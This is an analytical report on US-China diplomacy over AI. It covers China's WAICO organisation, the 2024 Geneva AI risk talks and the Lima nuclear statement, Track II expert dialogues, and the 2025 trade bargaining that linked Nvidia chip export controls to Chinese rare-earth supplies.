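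Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, has more modest expectations. She thinks WAICO has so far brought together work that China was already doing with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding and specific projects. But she sees one way it could make AI safer, which is by pressing Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously. This would benefit every country that uses those models. Some studies, she writes, have found leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak, or get to ignore their restrictions, than comparable Western ones.

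### What recipients want and what worries them

Governments that joined WAICO have given different reasons. Kazakhstan's draft decision, summarised by the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz, mentions gaining access to good practices and narrowing the technology gap. Cameroon's telecommunications minister told the Shanghai conference that AI brings cross-border security risks and that its governance must not marginalise developing countries, according to Fudan University. Russia evidently hopes to be a supplier, as Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, told Interfax that membership would help to promote Russian technology abroad.

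Iran asked for the most at the Beijing meeting. Its foreign ministry official called for affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and models, and warned that unilateral coercive measures widen the gaps between countries. China had removed its own criticism of such measures from the 2024 resolution to win Western sponsors. WAICO has very few Western-aligned members to object, so Iran could make the complaint there without China having to. Iran also proposed a department for AI ethics, and its delegation said some members received the idea well.

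Statements at a host's conference tend to be polite, and local news coverage does not always add an independent view. *Toward a Shared Future* (Biegon, 2025), an article for Kenya's public broadcaster, quotes the 2025 Action Plan and a Chinese spokesman but no Kenyan. It also says the plan proposed WAICO, which the plan does not mention. Governments' actions are often more revealing. India, for example, belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but did not join fellow members Brazil, Russia and South Africa in WAICO. The Hungarian university site Ludovika attributes this partly to the WAICO membership of Pakistan, India's rival, which relies heavily on Chinese weapons.

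Accepting Chinese technology can put a country's access to American technology at risk, as it did for Malaysia. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy Huawei's AI chips on a national scale. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explaining why. The US government had just warned companies that using those chips might violate US export controls. Malaysia still joined WAICO the following year.

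Dependence can also develop gradually. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical abilities, and asks whether they will adopt standards led by China. Suppose a tax authority sends its staff on a Chinese course, builds its system on a Chinese model and then writes its next tender around that model's software. Each decision is reasonable, but each makes it harder for a competitor to bid. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread this way, more through infrastructure and models than through official documents. If so, the safety standards of the exported products matter more than WAICO's founding text.

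Surveillance is another long-standing worry. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built in Addis Ababa, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. Chinese and African Union officials denied it. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Zambia, under a different president, later founded the Group of Friends with China.

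The report about Addis Ababa concerns a supplier spying on its customer, which any government would want to prevent. But the one about Uganda and Zambia concerns a government spying on its own citizens, and the officials responsible might see that ability as a reason to want the technology. A recipient government's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the public is safer. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warns in the CEIAS collection that training officials and setting standards can gradually turn state control of information into accepted international practice.

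### The American alternative

The United States has made its own offers. In September 2024, the same week that Wang presented his plan, the State Department and eight American technology companies announced a partnership to bring AI to developing countries, with more than $100 million in commitments. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. The 2024 partnership resembled aid, while the export programme is openly commercial and is meant to keep other countries using American technology.

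American suppliers still have the stronger chips and many of the most capable models, but access to them depends on the US government. Blablová mentions short-lived export licences for foreign access to models from the American AI company Anthropic, and suggests that China may look like the more predictable partner. China can also restrict exports, as it has done with rare earths. A government that wants to depend less on either country might run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, provided neither supplier forbids it.

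The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains against China. Observers regard WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Shortly before Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. Beijing risked little by doing so, since a refusal would support its claim to be the more open of the two powers. If Washington had accepted, it would have joined an organisation that includes several countries it forbids American companies to supply with advanced chips.

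## The 2024 Geneva talks and China's complaint about US restrictions

The training courses and free models that China offers developing countries give it little to bargain with in Washington, since the United States has plenty of its own. Official talks between the two governments on AI grew out of a November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists this as one of three deals from the summit, along with renewed military contacts and action against the drug fentanyl.

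In April 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold a first meeting, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May. The Japan Times (2024) reported that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

### The two delegations

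Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. It included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from four economic and technology agencies.

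Neither government explained why economic agencies attended a meeting about risk, but the agencies' regular work suggests possible reasons. The four Chinese agencies had all signed the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, so they could describe how China regulates its AI developers. The Foreign Ministry does not regulate them. The US Commerce Department housed the new AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test advanced models. The White House did not say which part of the department sent people, so officials responsible for export controls may also have attended.

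Neither government listed any defence officials, despite the concern about nuclear war. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) suggested that later rounds might include the defence departments.

### Two accounts of one meeting

The two governments issued no joint statement. Each published its own account the next day.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
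|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risk | The two sides compared their approaches to AI safety | Both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks |
| Development | AI should benefit developing and developed countries | AI should support economic and social development |
| Global rules | Build consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN should be the "main channel" |
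| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Further contact | Keep lines of communication open | Strengthen communication, including with the US |

Each government left out the other's complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in their Associated Press article, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that the White House did not explain what kind of misuse it meant. They added that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. China was negotiating its own UN resolution on AI that week, so its delegates in Geneva had a particular reason to mention the UN.

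The Chinese text, which the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced, states only that the delegation made clear its *yanzheng lichang* (严正立场) on American restrictions, without specifying what China asked for. CGTN translated the phrase as "solemn position" and Geopolitechs as "stern stance". Chinese diplomats use it for many kinds of formal objection. The text also describes part of the agenda as other issues of concern to each side (*gezi guanqie*, 各自关切). Geopolitechs translated this as "mutual concern", but the Chinese phrase could mean that each delegation brought its own list.

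### A subject closed in advance

The day before the meeting, a senior American official told reporters that the United States would not negotiate over its technology protection policies, the subject of China's complaint, or take part in technical collaboration or joint frontier research, according to BusinessLIVE. The official also said that China's rapid use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, a complaint Washington intended to raise at the talks.

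Protesting let China attend the talks without appearing to accept US export controls. If it had stayed away, it would have lost what it hoped to gain. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the South China Morning Post that China wanted insight, influence and a reputation as a responsible power. If the delegation had attended but not mentioned the controls, American officials might have concluded that they no longer mattered much to China. The Americans could easily tolerate the protest because they had already announced that they would offer nothing in response.

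The United States had ruled out a trade, so a Chinese delegation that wanted one had little reason to publish its terms. This makes the published record harder to interpret, because China's public account might have looked the same whether its delegation had come to bargain or only to object.

### Did China set a condition?

Participants later described the Chinese delegation as more insistent than the readouts suggest. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) does not name them or give their nationalities.

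In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He adds that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, "was rejected in 2024". He does not say who proposed the deal, whether it was rejected in Geneva, or which chips and safety measures it would have covered.

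A month after the meeting, China-US Focus reported, without giving a source, that the Chinese delegates had sought to reverse the limits on technology transfer and had proposed joint research projects instead. If the report is right, both requests concerned subjects that American officials had excluded the day before the meeting.

It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that China wanted relief from US restrictions and pressed for it at the talks. It did not make relief a condition for meeting, since its officials came to Geneva knowing that they would not get it. Former Biden administration officials say that China made progress on safety conditional on relief, but this is one side's account. None of the later accounts describes a safety measure that Beijing offered in exchange for specific relief.

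It is also unclear whether the argument over chips prevented a deal on safety. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Times that China's leaders authorised the talks out of real conviction but felt much less urgency than the Americans. He said they found loss of control over AI rather abstract and tended to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. If he is right, the Chinese delegates might have shown little interest in extreme risks even if Washington had been willing to discuss chips.

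Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted China's claims to be uninterested in human-level AI and unaware of its risks. He told The Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. If he is right, China's apparent indifference in Geneva may have been partly a bargaining tactic.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution in Washington, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Observers cited in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition in AI.

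Sullivan (2026) judges the meeting more kindly in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, conceding that it produced no significant results but noting that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. They therefore seem to have spent at least part of the seven hours discussing AI risk.

### Why there was no second round

Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing in late August 2024 and agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Wang also urged the United States to stop suppressing China in trade, science and technology, but the ministry did not present this as a condition for the second round.

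The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety and risk but no second round of talks. Sullivan told Wang that Washington would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used to undermine US security. The public record shows no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

Export controls are the most obvious explanation, but the timing only partly fits. In May 2024, the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington predicted that the controls would become much broader by the end of the year (ICAS 2024), and the Commerce Department did extend them in December. But the department had also tightened its chip rules in October 2023, only a month before Xi agreed to the talks, so new controls did not always keep China away. Wang also accepted a second round in August 2024, although Washington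 had not eased any of the controls.

The choice of delegates explains the disappointing first meeting better than the lack of a second, because if China had sent the wrong people, it could have sent others the next time. The problem Hass criticized would have taken longer to fix. Officials would first have had to agree on an agenda, and the phrase "at an appropriate time" set no deadline for either government to do so.

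Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, may also have played a part. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Yet it agreed to more AI talks the following month, at a meeting where Wang again told the United States to stop arming the island. Chinese officials were apparently willing to treat the two dialogues differently, at least in principle.

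The American election gave both governments a reason to wait. Biden had ended his re-election campaign in July, so any promise his officials made would soon depend on his successor. Manoj Harjani had warned in a piece for RSIS a week after the Geneva talks that a Trump administration might suspend the dialogue. Sullivan told The Times that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue it, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested".

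His account helps explain the lack of talks in 2025, though he served in the administration of the party that lost the election. It does not explain why the two governments did not meet again in the last months of 2024. The election, the wider controls and the lack of an agreed agenda could all have contributed, but no published account establishes how much each mattered. China did keep negotiating with Biden's officials about AI, however, and the two presidents reached an agreement on it that November.

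### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also called for careful consideration of the risks of military AI. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that the official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

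The statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse radar signals, warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a person decided whether to launch. Neither government agreed to inspections to check the other's compliance. A broader commitment would be difficult to obtain. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University regards a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

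Sullivan writes that even this limited statement took more than a year to negotiate. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022 and had been pressing China to match it. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would also expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Nover (2024) reported in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that China had been reluctant for months to discuss nuclear arms at all.

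In Lima, China accepted an agreement on AI risk without receiving any easing of the chip controls in return. Xi criticised American export controls at the same meeting, according to The Public's Radio. Based on the public record, Beijing therefore did not make relief from the controls a condition for every such agreement.

The result fits a case in which both governments benefit from the agreement itself, so neither has to offer the other anything more to secure it. But it is weak evidence about more demanding agreements, because Chinese leaders presumably had no wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. The promise therefore required them to give up nothing they wanted, apart from some diplomatic unity with Russia. An agreement to restrict the training of advanced models, or to admit American inspectors to Chinese laboratories, would require China to give up much more, and it might well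 demand chips in return.

The US and China still made some progress on AI risk in Lima, despite the lack of a second round of talks. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, called the Lima statement the most significant advance from otherwise modest bilateral discussions. The negotiators had worked on a single sentence that both sides understood, whereas the Geneva delegates had tried to cover all of AI risk in one day.

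### The unofficial dialogues

Chinese and American experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before their presidents did. They met in Track II dialogues, which are private talks among academics, former officials and others outside government, often held with their governments' knowledge. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one, said on the Brookings podcast that such meetings let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability".

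The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held eleven rounds by January 2025. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who led the American team, said in a Brookings webinar (*How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, transcript, 2025) that the two teams had agreed humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, a principle the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in Lima.

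Other participants said that before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how AI can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the memos countered a dangerous line of reasoning. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand AI's faults and will rush it into service, they have a reason to cut corners on safety themselves. Written evidence that Chinese experts know about those faults makes cutting corners harder to justify.

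For the dialogue, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed war games in which an AI system causes an accident during a crisis. She disguised the countries so that players could not tell whose system had failed. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The participants put nuclear weapons in their first set of scenarios without knowing whether they were ready to discuss the subject, and found that they could.

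The teams also wrote a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when the teams debated terms such as "meaningful human control", they were mapping how the two countries' assumptions differed as well as looking for a common definition. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, saw an encouraging precedent in the glossary of nuclear terms that China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

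It is uncertain how much the Track II talks contributed to the Lima statement. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in such talks on military AI, told NPR in an interview included in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue". Shanahan and Kahl both took part in the work they describe, and they may overrate it. Human control was already American policy, so the experts' main contribution was probably evidence that influential Chinese specialists could accept it. Sullivan values Track II talks but considers them no substitute for direct negotiation between governments.

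Sarah Beran, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, gave NPR a clearer example of an idea moving from unofficial talks to official ones. After China cut off military contacts in 2022, American officials used Track II meetings to suggest the level and topics of renewed talks between the two militaries. They then took the suggestions into formal negotiations, and the presidents announced the result at Woodside. The participants' accounts of Lima do not trace the steps in the same way.

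Unofficial meetings continued before and after the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that one group of experts met in Thailand around the same time. In August 2024, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took part in a separate dialogue, according to *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), an announcement from CPIFA, the Chinese host.

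Participants in these dialogues cannot license chip exports, so Chinese experts gain nothing by refusing to discuss safety until the Americans ease restrictions. Export controls and sanctions still affect the atmosphere of the talks. Xiao Qian said in the Brookings webinar that new sanctions sometimes made the dialogue more difficult, though the two teams kept meeting.

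## AI chips in the 2025 US–China trade negotiations

Unlike the experts in the unofficial dialogues, the officials who began bargaining over chips in trade talks in 2025 had the power to license them. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. By April, President Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China had raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 percent. Each government had also begun to withhold exports that the other needed.

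Over the next eight months, Washington eased or suspended several controls that it had justified on national security grounds. The evidence that it did so in exchange for something is stronger for some controls than for others.

| Date in 2025 | What Washington did | What it sought in return | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Required a licence for H20 sales to China | Nothing stated | Bessent called the control a "negotiating chip" three months later |
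| 12 May | Cut tariffs | Lower Chinese tariffs, an end to other retaliation | Joint statement, which does not mention chips |
| June | Dropped a threat to student visas and agreed to lift other restrictions | Rare earths and magnets | Statements by both governments |
| July | Promised H20 licences | Rare-earth magnets | US Commerce Secretary; China called it an American initiative |
| August | Issued H20 licences | 15 percent of the sales revenue, from Nvidia | Trump |
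| 30 October | Suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Suspension of China's newest rare-earth controls | Both governments |
| 8 December | Allowed H200 sales | 25 percent of the sales revenue | Trump |

### April: the H20 and the magnets

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. According to the company's regulatory filing, quoted by TipRanks, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read stored data. Bandwidth matters a great deal for running a trained model, because the processor spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters. Nvidia had cut the H20's computing power to satisfy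 the earlier rules but left its bandwidth high.

Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. The US restriction on chip sales to China also had a security argument behind it, separate from trade. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, quotes a group alleging that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of existing rules. No American official publicly offered to lift the restriction in return for anything.

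On 4 April, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven heavy rare-earth metals and for magnets made with them. Nearly all refining of these metals happens in China, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). The magnets go into electric motors, missiles and aircraft. They make up a tiny part of a car's cost, but manufacturers can't finish the car without them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week that May because it had run short of magnets.

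Rare earths thus gave Beijing faster leverage than chips gave Washington. A car factory with a few weeks' supply of magnets stops when they run out, whereas a Chinese AI company that cannot buy new chips keeps working with the ones it has and falls behind over months or years. New refineries outside China take years to build, so the United States could not quickly escape the pressure. China could also adjust the pressure, since its Commerce Ministry can approve licences slowly, quickly or only for certain customers. But using this leverage weakens it, because each shortage gives foreign governments and manufacturers a reason to pay for refineries elsewhere, much as American chip controls have given China a reason to build its own chip industry.

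### May and June: a truce and two disputes about what it covered

In Geneva on 12 May, a year after talks on AI risk in the same city, the United States and China each suspended or removed most of their new tariffs for 90 days. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China also promised to suspend or remove "non-tariff countermeasures" taken since 2 April. The statement does not mention chips, AI or rare earths, and the law firm White & Case noted that it does not specify which countermeasures China would lift.

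American officials expected magnet exports to resume after Geneva. On 29 May, a reporter asked China's Commerce Ministry under what conditions it would cancel the April controls. The spokeswoman, He Yongqian, named no conditions and replied that controlling items with military uses was common international practice (MOFCOM 2025). If the controls were ordinary regulation, they were not a countermeasure, and the Geneva promise did not cover them. Naming conditions would also have conceded that the controls were negotiable.

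Beijing had its own complaint, about a US warning on Ascend chips, the AI processors made by China's Huawei. On 13 May, the day after the truce, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a notice saying that using the chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls. Officials then softened the wording. The later version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), only alerts industry to "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

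The change did not satisfy the Chinese Commerce Ministry, which said on 19 May that the substance was the same and that the guidance seriously violated the consensus reached in Geneva (CGTN, *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*, 2025). Two days later it warned that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be liable under China's law against foreign sanctions (Wang, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, 2025). By 2 June the ministry's list of violations also included a halt to American sales of chip-design software and the planned revocation of Chinese students' visas (Xinhua, *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva*, 2025).

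The published Geneva text does not forbid any of these actions. Either the negotiators had reached an unpublished understanding, or China treated a tariff truce as a freeze on every kind of restriction. Unlike the usual dispute over technology access, the Huawei dispute concerned chips that China makes and wants to use and sell.

The negotiators met again in London in early June. PC Gamer reported that Trump said afterwards that Beijing would supply "full magnets" and any necessary rare earths, while Washington would drop its threat to student visas. On 27 June China's Commerce Ministry said that it would approve export applications that met its conditions and that the United States would "correspondingly" (*xiangying*, 相应) cancel a series of restrictions. The ministry was officially describing a trade, though it did not name the restrictions. In early July the design-software companies said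 they could sell to China again.

In MNI's *China Advisors Hopeful Of US Trade Deal By Mid-August*, Wang Yiwei, an academic at Renmin University in Beijing, predicted faster rare-earth approvals in exchange for looser controls on mature semiconductors, the older kinds used in cars and appliances.

### July: H20 sales return

Nvidia announced on 14 July that Washington had assured it that it would receive H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision to Reuters the next day, saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). He told CNBC that American negotiators had promised the Chinese that sales would resume as part of the magnets deal. CRN Asia's *Nvidia and AMD to resume AI Chip sales to China* cites a Bloomberg report in which Bessent called the Nvidia controls a "negotiating chip".

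China did not confirm this. Asked about the chips, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China opposed the use of technology and trade to "maliciously blockade and suppress China". A few days later the Commerce Ministry said that the United States had offered on its own initiative (*zhudong*, 主动) to approve the sales, which would mean that China owed nothing in return.

Both accounts could be partly true. Lutnick had an incentive to present an unpopular decision as a concession made in exchange for magnets that American factories needed, and the Chinese ministry had an incentive to deny trading a strategic metal for a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The American account is better supported on the main point, because a cabinet member who had taken part in the talks gave it on the record twice in one day. But no published document records the exchange, and Lutnick gave no quantities.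 Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that the importance of the sales would depend on their quantity, and that a million H20s could significantly narrow the American lead in AI.

Lutnick also argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and he called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to NTD. The H20 runs Nvidia's software, which programmers around the world already use, so a company that keeps buying it has less reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's chips. If Lutnick was right, the sales served American interests anyway, and it is hard to see why China should have supplied magnets in exchange.

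### August: a price for Nvidia and a request for memory

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. He had asked for 20 percent, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated the figure down. Trump recalled telling Huang that the country should get a payment "because I'm giving you a release", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025).

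The arrangement tied relief from export controls to payments from American companies, and China was not a party to it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional. Nvidia said in a filing later that month, quoted by Capital Brief, that officials had issued some licences and expected a 15 percent payment, but had published no regulation requiring it. The company had not yet shipped any H20s under those licences.

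Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) expected the deal to be a one-off, but Trump suggested otherwise. He ruled out selling Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation, then said he might agree if Nvidia made them worse, or "enhanced" them in "a negative way" (The National, 2025). His press secretary said the government might extend the arrangement to other companies and products.

The two governments extended their tariff truce by another 90 days that week. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) repeats China's promise about non-tariff countermeasures almost word for word and again does not mention chips.

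Just before the extension, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted easier access to high-bandwidth memory (Dawn, *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, 2025). Manufacturers place stacks of this memory beside an AI processor to supply it with data quickly. The Biden administration had restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024.

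The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither government confirmed it. It described what Chinese officials told outside experts, which could have been a formal demand, a test of the American reaction or a complaint. The report is still plausible because memory was a known weakness of China's chip industry. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) explains that the controls make it harder for Chinese companies to make their own AI chips, and quotes an insider saying that easing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's leading chip manufacturer.

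China reportedly asked the United States to ease its controls on memory, which Huawei needs to produce chips that compete with Nvidia's. Washington was instead offering to keep China as a customer for finished chips such as the H20, which give Chinese developers computing power but take customers away from Huawei. The fact sheet on the autumn agreement does not mention easing the memory controls.

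### September to October: two new controls and the Busan truce

The 29 September rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries, known as the affiliates rule, upset this truce. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it covered subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, of companies on a separate list of military buyers, and of some people and companies under financial sanctions. Suppliers could no longer rely on checking a customer's name against a list and would have to find out who owned the customer.

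China answered on 9 October by expanding its rare-earth controls and applying them worldwide, so that a foreign factory might need Chinese permission to export a product containing very small amounts of Chinese material. This copied the American rules on chips that foreign factories make with American tools. China also said that officials would examine applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and new controls on critical software.

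Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists these commitments, among others:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspend the controls of 9 October | Suspend the affiliates rule for one year from 10 November |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers | Cut the tariff linked to the drug fentanyl by 10 percentage points |
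| End investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain | Suspend measures against Chinese shipbuilding and shipping for one year |
| Buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 | Keep higher tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |

Officials openly linked the US suspension of the affiliates rule to China's pause on rare-earth controls. Kharon reported that Bessent announced the two together, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the same two suspensions. The other concessions are less certain. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* notes that the White House claimed more Chinese concessions than the two governments had jointly announced, including the general licences, which the White House fact sheet calls a "de facto removal" of China's earlier controls.

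The Busan agreement mostly returned the two governments to where they had been in September. Each suspended a measure that was less than six weeks old, and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. A government can repeatedly introduce a restriction and then trade its removal for concessions, and outsiders often can't tell whether it wanted the restriction for its own sake. David Feith, a former National Security Council official under Trump, believes that the affiliates rule made sense and that Washington made a real concession by suspending it. He told the Senate that the administration "shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation", which let blacklisted companies go back to buying through subsidiaries (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

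The truce also held back American controls that it did not mention, which in effect gave China some protection against future restrictions. A Democratic congressman complained that, by July 2026, the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported that the department had held off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the South China Morning Post that Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement. They had interpreted the Geneva truce the same way.

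The affiliates rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026 unless Washington acted, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. The two leaders agreed to extend the truce, and its next deadline is 10 January 2027.

### December: the H200

The Busan fact sheet did not mention AI chips, but Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed them, though not Nvidia's Blackwell. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. He said he had informed Xi, who "responded positively".

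The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, yet Trump named no Chinese concession in exchange for allowing its sale to China. The decision may have been a goodwill gesture to protect the truce, since He Lifeng had spoken to Bessent and Greer by video a few days earlier about carrying out the Busan agreement. This is only an inference from the timing, and lobbying by Nvidia is at least as good an explanation. Pakistan Today reported that members of Congress had kept limits on such sales out of a defence bill the week before Trump's decision.

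The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. It would review applications case by case, require independent testing of the chips in the United States, and cap sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. To get around the ban on export taxes, the administration charged a 25 percent import tariff on the chips when they entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

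### How security controls became negotiable

Washington could bargain with these controls because few people had to agree. The government had imposed the H20 requirement by writing to Nvidia, without publishing a rule. Members of Congress who disagreed could hold hearings or try to pass a law.

Officials also changed their description of the H20. In April they told Nvidia that the chip might strengthen a Chinese supercomputer, but in August Trump called it "obsolete". The chip had not changed, but American manufacturers had run short of magnets. Calling it old let the administration ease a security control without admitting that it had accepted a risk. Some officials also had a real argument for easing the control, which was that keeping Chinese developers on American technology was better for security than driving them to Huawei. Huang had long said the same, and reported that controls had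 cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50.

Members of both parties objected to the H20 decision. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called it "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of DeepSeek. After the H200 decision, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining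 chip".

These critics have a good case against trading a security control for magnets, whatever the H20's real military value. Such a trade gives Chinese officials reason to doubt that the next control is motivated by security, and it teaches them that a magnet shortage can get controls eased. But a president also has security reasons to settle when the country's car and weapons factories may soon stop, and neither Krishnamoorthi nor Moolenaar explained in those statements how else he should have obtained the magnets.

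### China turns the chips away

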